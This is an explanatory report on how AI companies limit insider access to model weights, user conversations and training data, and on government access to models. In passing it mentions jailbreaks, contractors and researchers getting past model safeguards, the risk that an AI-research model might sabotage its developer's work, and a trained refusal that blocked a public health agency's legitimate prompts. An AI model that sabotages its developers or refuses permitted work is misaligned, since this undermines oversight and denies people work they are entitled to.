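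- For weapons, the main danger is that large numbers of people use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, than from a theft.
- Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model, so they did not significantly affect the level of risk.
- For models that can do AI research, the danger was mainly that the model itself would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

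The first reason is fairly convincing for the models of the time. A published jailbreak might arm thousands of amateurs, which a thief who kept the weights private would not do. Critics replied that people could steal the weights for other reasons, such as their commercial value, and that the copies could then spread.

The second depends on a number Anthropic did not give. Critics pointed out that "systems that process model weights" was undefined. If the phrase covered every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted tool, it might apply to a large share of the technical staff.

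Critics also rejected the third reason. A less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 also had to be adequate for the first models that needed it and every later one until a higher level took over. Under the 2025 policy, that might not happen until models could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Another objection is that the exclusion undermines protection against outsiders. Anthropic still promised to keep out organised criminals, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account. Controls such as hardware security keys make logins harder to steal, but this only partly answers the objection.

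### Was Anthropic already breaking the old rule?

Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May, eight days after it narrowed the standard, and the timing made critics suspicious. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 security standard in time, its policy required equally strong temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could not take those measures either, it had to delete the weights. An obvious explanation for the timing is that Anthropic's defences met only the narrowed standard.

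Nobody outside the company has shown this. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late review might have found a weakness. Anthropic explained why it thought the narrower standard was safe, but it gave no reason in its changelog entry for making the change that week.

The amendment seems to have followed Anthropic's own procedure. Critics noticed it within days because the changelog was public, whereas the NSA's misreading of its court order stayed hidden for more than two years. But the procedure gave no one outside the company a chance to object before the model came out.

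That March, Anthropic had dropped another promise, which was to define its tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by a journalist, accused the company of releasing a model without meeting requirements it had previously promised to meet. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken anything, since it had changed the commitment first. A company that can amend its own policy can avoid breaking a promise by changing it in time.

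### Who counts as an insider at a cloud company

Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit on machines that other companies control. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this broke Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop corporate spies, but an executive at one of these companies could give a team physical access to the machines, and extracting the weights would then not be very difficult.

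Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 everywhere it ran its models and had made no exceptions for cloud companies. Clinton later told Habryka that the May amendment addressed the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. Another Anthropic employee agreed that the threat Habryka described was out of scope.

On that reading, an executive at Amazon could be an "insider" at Anthropic. The staff member cited a US government definition of insider threats based on authorised access rather than employer. Habryka had assumed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, and thought the broader reading might cover 2,000 to 3,000. The staff member disputed this, writing that more people inside the company than outside it would meet the definition. In a later reply, the staff member said the exclusion did not apply to cloud workers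 who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

Under the invented figure used earlier, each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft in five years is then about 4 percent with 75 people and about 71 percent with 2,500.

Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three cloud companies would try such a theft within a year. The more serious problem is that an outside reader and the company's own staff could disagree so widely about whom the promise covered. The staff member said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

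### What later versions say

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown software flaws, but it changed its explanation. It wrote that defending against them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

| Date | Insiders outside ASL-3 security | Anthropic's explanation |
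|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | None in the footnote |
| May 2025 | Anyone with access to systems that process weights, or able to request it; anyone working for a state | Theft by these people adds little risk |
| February 2026 | The same group with access to such systems | The company has not yet achieved the security needed |

Both explanations can be true, because a protection can be both unnecessary and infeasible. But the second is a much more important admission, because it means that in early 2026 the company, by its own account, could not promise to stop a theft by the people best placed to commit one. Those people still faced the second approver and the bandwidth cap, so a theft might have been difficult.

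Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. The policy no longer lists specific controls for future safety levels, because the company found such lists "overly rigid". It now separates what the company will do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

The industry column contains the strongest statement about insiders in any of these documents. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should be unable to use a model to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This would address the problem of a chief executive who can command every key holder, but it is only a recommendation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry column on its own, because the world might be less safe if one company stopped while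 others went ahead.

Anthropic's plan for that stage relies more on watching people than on blocking them. In its safety roadmap, the company says it wants central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and models (Anthropic, 2026). It wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems might be able to automate AI research as soon as early 2027, so the more important July deadline could come several months too late. Both targets are public goals, not firm commitments.

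The company has also looked at isolated networks like those in the draft SL5 standard. It planned to finish a first study by 15 May 2026, then postponed it to 30 September and said it was sceptical that such networks were feasible within a year or two. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) was more encouraging in October, reporting that staff had built a prototype to measure how much the isolation would slow their work. The prototype did not have matching physical security. The company also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

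### What outside reviewers think of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. The scores measure how well each framework handles risk in general, so they are only indirect evidence about technical limits on access to model weights.

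*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that the roadmap and risk reports in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite still rest largely on self-reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe but decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

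A staff member defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. That is true, but it supports the critics as much as the company, because the older versions looked more binding than they were.

Anthropic has accepted some outside checking. About once a year, a third party must review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the trustees ask for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements.

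Nobody has published an audit of an AI company comparable to the 2016 audit of the NSA, in which auditors inspected the agency's sites. A reviewer who only reads a risk report is unlikely to find problems such as an unlocked server rack.

### Insiders and intruders so far

The clearest insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. According to the US indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year starting in May 2022, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google found most of the uploads only after it checked his network history at the end of 2023. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

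Ding took documents about chips and software, not model weights. The limit on those documents was policy-based, because Google's systems did not block the uploads. An audit exposed the uploads, but months too late to keep the files secret.

In October 2026 TechSpot reported the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by OpenAI executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still undecided. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. If the accusation is true, a bandwidth cap would not have helped, because the target was conversation.

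The same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

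The result fits Anthropic's claim that it separates sensitive networks from ordinary ones. But it is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because breaking into an office system is a different test from trying to copy a model.

A less publicised incident involved people with legitimate access. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes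 of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

The contractors did not need the weights to get around an important safeguard. Their case also shows a weakness in monitoring, because the company learned of the problem from a tip, although it responded very quickly once it knew.

None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of a leading company's secret weights, but companies do not always publicise break-ins. In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public.

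### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so it has to cover insiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

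California's law sets no minimum strength for the protection, so a company could comply by describing weak controls and following them. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the explanation can come after the change. Anthropic handles these duties in a separate compliance document, so California can't necessarily enforce the promises about insiders in the company's voluntary policy.

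SB 53's rule on reporting thefts is also narrow. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. This definition is better because a stolen copy may circulate for years before anyone is hurt.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and for the buildings and machines that hold them. A code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed explains what this involves. The companies must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They must vet people who can read or change unreleased weights, limit how many people have such access, and get independent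 security reviews. They must also report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the Commission the closest equivalent AI companies have to the court that supervised the NSA. However, the code is voluntary, so a company may show that it meets the law in another way, and the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute.

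Another proposal is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic says it has committed to this, and plans to publish by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and what they should see. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

An evaluator working inside an AI company could ask to watch its controls block an attempt at unauthorized copying. However, proposals for such evaluators focus mainly on testing models, so evaluators would need explicit permission to test the company's own security as well. They would also be insiders, so if they could reach the model weights, the company would have to protect the weights from them too.

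### Do AI companies rely on the NSA's kind of limit?

The third premise of the argument from the NSA case, that AI companies protect their weights with rules that their systems don't enforce, is probably false for most employees of the leading companies. According to the companies, an ordinary employee who tried to open the weights would fail, and even someone entitled to request access to Claude's weights would need a colleague's approval, which Snowden did not need to copy files.

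The premise is closer to the truth for people who work directly with the weights. Technical controls apply to them, but in February 2026 Anthropic would not promise that those controls could stop them. The public documents contain almost nothing about the administrators who run the controls. If an administrator can approve a fake request or raise the cap alone, the limits on that person are little more than written rules.

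An AI company can change what its framework promises about insiders as soon as its own leaders agree, as Anthropic did in 2025. That was only one amendment at one company, and Anthropic published its reasons. Other companies may have weaker promises that nobody has examined as closely.

The public documents also leave out whether testers posing as malicious employees have copied a model, and how many people count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's 2025 argument for excluding those insiders relied on there being few of them, but neither the amendment nor the February 2026 list of controls gives a number.

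## Limits on the use of training data and user conversations

Limits on copying suit model weights because the files are huge and few people need their own copy, but neither is true of data. With bandwidth capped at 1 megabit per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model takes 185 days, while stealing 1 gigabyte of conversations takes about 2.2 hours. If an average conversation is 5,000 characters long, that gigabyte holds 200,000 of them. A blackmailer might want just one, which would take 0.04 seconds to transfer.

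Some employees also need to read the data to investigate users who seem to be planning crimes, find out why a model gave a bad answer, or check examples before training on them. The company has to let these employees read some records while keeping them out of others, as the NSA had to do with its databases.

An AI company's old logs may be harder to search than the NSA's databases, which were built for searching. OpenAI told a court in May 2025 that it had no system for finding particular content in a large set of stored ChatGPT conversations. The newspapers suing OpenAI say this was false. Even if it was true, the lack of a search tool is a weak protection, because an engineer can build one.

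### Who can open a conversation

Anthropic says that, by default, its employees cannot read users' chats on its consumer plans. It makes exceptions if the user agrees to share a chat as feedback, or if designated safety staff need to see it to enforce the company's usage policy.

Anthropic gives more detail about business customers who use its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can open a stored conversation, for example after software flags it as potentially harmful. The system records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls resemble the National Research Council's design of isolation, a guard and an audit. But Anthropic does not say whether a second person has to approve each review, or who reads the log. Some business customers can get their own record of accesses, which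 lets people outside Anthropic do part of the checking.

Employees who only want to know how people use the product may not need to read any chats. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that groups conversations and shows staff the general patterns. It leaves out groups that are too small, because a pattern shared by only three people could identify them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that staff who use Clio for research do not get access to the raw conversations.

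Access to training data can be much more restricted when the reader is an opponent in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copying their articles, and their experts needed to search its training data. OpenAI proposed that they do so in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops it would supply. In a motion, the news organisations complain that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one of the experts' machines. The newspapers' lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but it shows how much control OpenAI's administrators had over the experts' work.

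### Keeping less data, and removing names

A deletion schedule limits how much data an insider can misuse, because no employee can read deleted data, whatever their privileges. OpenAI normally deletes its safety logs of business customers' requests after 30 days. With steady traffic, a company that keeps every conversation for five years holds about 60 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. But the schedule is a setting that managers can lengthen.

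Companies also remove identifying details from chats. Before anyone reviews consumer chats for training, Anthropic separates them from the user's email address and other account details, according to its article *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. It also uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. This makes it harder to look up a particular person, but the text may still identify them. People tell search engines much less than they tell chatbots, yet when the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches in 2006 with users' names replaced by numbers, within days reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

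The strongest option is not to store the conversation at all, which AI companies sell to some businesses as "zero data retention". When it is on, OpenAI's system ignores any instruction to save a response, even from the customer's own programmer. The limit on the programmer is therefore technically enforced, but OpenAI still controls the system, and customers have to trust that it keeps nothing else. Exceptions include images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which the company retains because US law requires it to report such material.

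Stored data helps a company catch dangerous users. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and software that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it could miss the pattern. For this reason, from 9 June 2026 Anthropic required customers who had been promised zero retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. For many uses of data, though, Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, is right that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

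### Encryption with a key the company lacks

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the 30-day rule, and Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In August OpenAI previewed a system that allowed monitoring while keeping zero retention. Anthropic announced a similar system less than three months after its 30-day rule took effect and put it into public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

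Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and sends any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's software sends the company a narrow safety signal without the text behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

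If an AI company has no readable copy of a bank's stored chats, its employees can't browse them. But the scanning software has to read the text, so even with confidential computing, the customer still has to trust whoever updates that software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such mechanisms give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but names software updates and appeals among the remaining difficulties. Sending warnings to the customer is also of little use if the customer is planning the attack.

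### Differential privacy

All these limits apply to stored records, but a model trained on those records can also reveal them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, mathematically bounds how much the model can reveal.

Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

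P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, though the usual definition allows a tiny chance of exceeding this bound. The smaller ε is, the less the finished model can reveal about whether the record was there. During training, engineers limit how far each record can shift the weights and then add random noise.

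Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain worker's chat about an illness was in the training data. With ε = 1, nothing the employer learns from the model can raise that estimate above about 2.7 percent. With ε = 8, the limit is about 97 percent, so the worker has hardly any protection. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore tells people very little about how well their data is protected.

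The definition of a "record" matters as much as ε. If the guarantee covers single conversations and somebody has had 100 conversations about the same illness, the guarantee for that person weakens from ε to 100ε. The noise also makes models worse. VaultGemma, a small model that Google trained this way and released in 2025 with ε of at most 2, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

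Differential privacy does not stop an employee from opening the original chats. But once a model has been trained with it, nobody can weaken that model's privacy guarantee. Managers can only weaken the guarantee for the next model, by choosing a larger ε.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. In January 2025 the Times and other news organisations asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting stored conversations, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduced Times articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company had still not said whether it would do so without an order.

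Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. This applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, Wang rejected OpenAI's request to reconsider.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that connected their software to OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. Without the order, OpenAI would normally have erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

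The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or customers with zero retention. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that it had not meant to include Enterprise customers, though it could have decided otherwise. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to keep.

OpenAI said it kept the saved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang stressed at the May hearing that the order was "not forever". The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October.

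The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) only partly ended OpenAI's duty to preserve chats. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue saving new chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the newspapers had named. In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held data from April to September of that year. It presumably had some from April because chats deleted that month were still waiting for erasure when the preservation order arrived.

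### Did OpenAI obey, and what happened to the chats?

A court order to keep data is a policy-based limit on the company, and it does not itself stop deletion software, which keeps running until somebody changes it. In their July 2026 motion, the news organisations allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply, and that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected as evidence because it had deleted them. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). The motion is one side's account, though it quotes Wang as saying in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about compliance.

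The 20 million were a sample from the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI stores, not just those it had kept because of the order. OpenAI fought handing them over, but in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision that it must. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang had relied on three safeguards: the small size of the sample, the removal of identities, and a standing court order restricting how the lawyers could use the evidence.

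Removing identities proved difficult. OpenAI's software made about 19 billion redactions in the roughly 15 million logs discussed at a hearing, or more than 1,200 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI then supplied a version with fewer redactions. Privacy and usefulness are hard to balance in any large set of chats, because the details that identify people are often the ones that make the text meaningful. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, also with identities removed.

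The case is a useful test of limits on data because most are designed to stop curious employees, and a court can get past some of them much more easily than an employee can.

| Limit | Against a curious employee | Against a court order to keep or produce data |
|---|---|---|
| Access approval and logs | Blocks most staff, deters approved reviewers | Little protection, since the company must open the data itself |
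| Short retention | Protects older chats | Fails for new chats once the order suspends deletion |
| Removing identities | Hinders searches for a named person | Reduces what the recipient learns |
| Not storing chats | Leaves no stored record to open | Strong, unless a court can make the company start recording |
| Keys held by the customer | Blocks reading of stored chats | The company has only encrypted copies, but a court can order the customer to unlock them |
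| Differential privacy | None for the original chats | None for the original chats |

### A change in the terms on training

In 2024 Anthropic took an "opt-in" approach to training on customers' data, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). On 28 August 2025 it told consumers it wanted to train on their chats and coding sessions. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, reported that users had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October, after which anyone who had not chosen could not keep using Claude.

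Users who agreed also let Anthropic keep their data for five years, while those who refused stayed on the existing 30-day schedule. The switch was on by default, according to *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a guide from ICAI, an Indian accountants' institute. The FBI's experience suggests that the default setting mattered a great deal, because the bureau's searches fell steeply when it changed a default.

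Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* says that the change covered only new or resumed chats. It did not affect business customers. Users can change their choice later, and Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation in future training.

A developer cannot easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. Training spreads the effect of each text across a vast number of weights, mixed with the effects of other texts, so no single part of the model holds one person's chat. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the conversation, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the weights until the model stops producing the material, but researchers have often restored the supposedly forgotten knowledge with a little more training. A chat that appeared once in a huge collection may have left almost nothing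 to recover, but the user has no way to find out.

### Who can change these limits, and how quickly

Snowden's phrase "can change at any time" fits the companies' own data rules well. Anthropic gave consumers about six weeks to accept its training terms. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it first notifies them in writing. Neither change requires the agreement of anyone outside the company.

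Customers can influence data policies, but large businesses have far more influence than individual consumers. Anthropic worked with more than 100 businesses, including the largest US banks, to design its replacement for the 30-day rule. Consumers who disliked the 2025 terms could turn off a setting or stop using the service.

A court imposed the preservation order on OpenAI, and this change came faster. The company could not give its users a notice period, and from the day the judge signed the order it could no longer keep its promise to delete their chats. The surveillance court had tightened the limits on the NSA's searches of Americans' phone records, but this court weakened the protection of private conversations, for a legitimate purpose and over the company's objections. Outside control of a limit therefore does not always protect the people whose data is at stake.

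Because a company can hardly undo training on a conversation, a notice period before training protects users better than a right to object afterwards.

The strongest limits apply mostly to business customers. OpenAI's private monitoring does not cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic also designed its version for business customers. A person who asks either company's chatbot about a divorce or an illness from an ordinary account depends mainly on a deletion schedule and on rules about which employees may read the conversation.

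## Government access to models and to what they hold

A government agency can reach an AI company's models or data in four main ways. It can test a model before release, become a customer, run a copy of the weights on its own machines, or order the company to hand over users' conversations. Technical controls can greatly limit the agency's access in some of these cases but do almost nothing in others.

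| Route | What limits the agency | What the company can block | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Search and surveillance law | Only the disclosure of data it does not hold or cannot read | The agency's own rules on searches |
| Testing before release | A voluntary, unpublished framework | Anything beyond the access it has granted | The agency's knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
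| Agency as customer | The contract and general law | Uses that its own servers can detect | Little but the contract, if the model runs elsewhere |
| Weights on government machines | The contract, general law and the agency's own rules | Very little, except by withholding the next model | Refusals trained into the model, which more training can weaken |

### Orders to hand over conversations

PRISM relied on compelled disclosure, in which the government named an account and the company had to hand over its messages. An AI company that stores chats could face the same demand. In 2024 Congress widened the range of businesses that must obey Section 702 directives, and the new definition probably covers the large AI companies. The directives are secret, so the public can't tell whether any of these companies has received one. In ordinary criminal cases, US investigators generally need a warrant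 to read stored messages.

The lawsuit against OpenAI showed that limits on a company's own staff do not protect users' messages from a legal order, and that a court may even order the company to keep messages it would otherwise delete. Once a government agency has the messages, only the law and the agency's own search rules protect them, and the FBI broke such rules many thousands of times.

An agency may also be able to buy what it would otherwise need a court's permission to get. In a brief accompanying their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT argue that no US statute prevents such purchases of Americans' data. An AI company can refuse to sell its users' chats, but it has no control over a browser extension that copies them and sells them to a data broker.

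### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates new models before the public can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part voluntarily since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

How much the agency gains depends on how its testers reach the model. If they send questions to the company's servers, the company can record each question and close the account at any time. If they receive the weights, the company can do neither. Either way, the testers learn how to make the model misbehave, and the company can't take that knowledge back.

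On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Duque's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (2026) explains that it directs agencies to strengthen their own defences and sets up a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models. The government could get access to these models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the forum post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Trump had delayed the order because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

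The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required licences anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The forum post had already objected to the secrecy, noting that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and so could not learn how the review of their models works. Without the text, outsiders also can't tell what kind of access the testers get or what happens to a company that refuses.

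### The export order of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without needing a licensing law. Its export-control order covered foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

The government was concerned about hacking. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official said anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

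Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that defenders routinely did them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute.

Others doubted that hacking was the real reason for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order was part of an existing dispute over military use of Claude. The government disclosed no specific threat, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

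The legal basis was also new. Export controls usually restrict transfers of sensitive technology, but this order covered the use of a model, as Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) noted. The government has a reasonable case. Loveless, an export lawyer, points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the controls have always reached software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern things like an advanced model with both civilian and military uses. But a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model itself, so the comparison with exporting software is imperfect.

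About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and both became available again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

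By then OpenAI had agreed, under government pressure, to offer its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress says the administration has created a de facto licensing system. In June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called it the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and applied only after release.

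"De facto" seems fair because no statute requires a company to ask permission, but one that could suddenly lose its best model has a strong reason to.

### Claude and "all lawful uses"

When an agency is a customer, the contract sets what it may do with the model. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over two sentences of such terms. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

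US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense had its own models, called Claude Gov, which it accessed through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

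Those prohibitions were policy-based limits. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

Claude's training could still lead it to refuse a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A trained refusal can therefore stop an agency where a contract would not, but it can also block legitimate work, and it is less predictable than a written rule.

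In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

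On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

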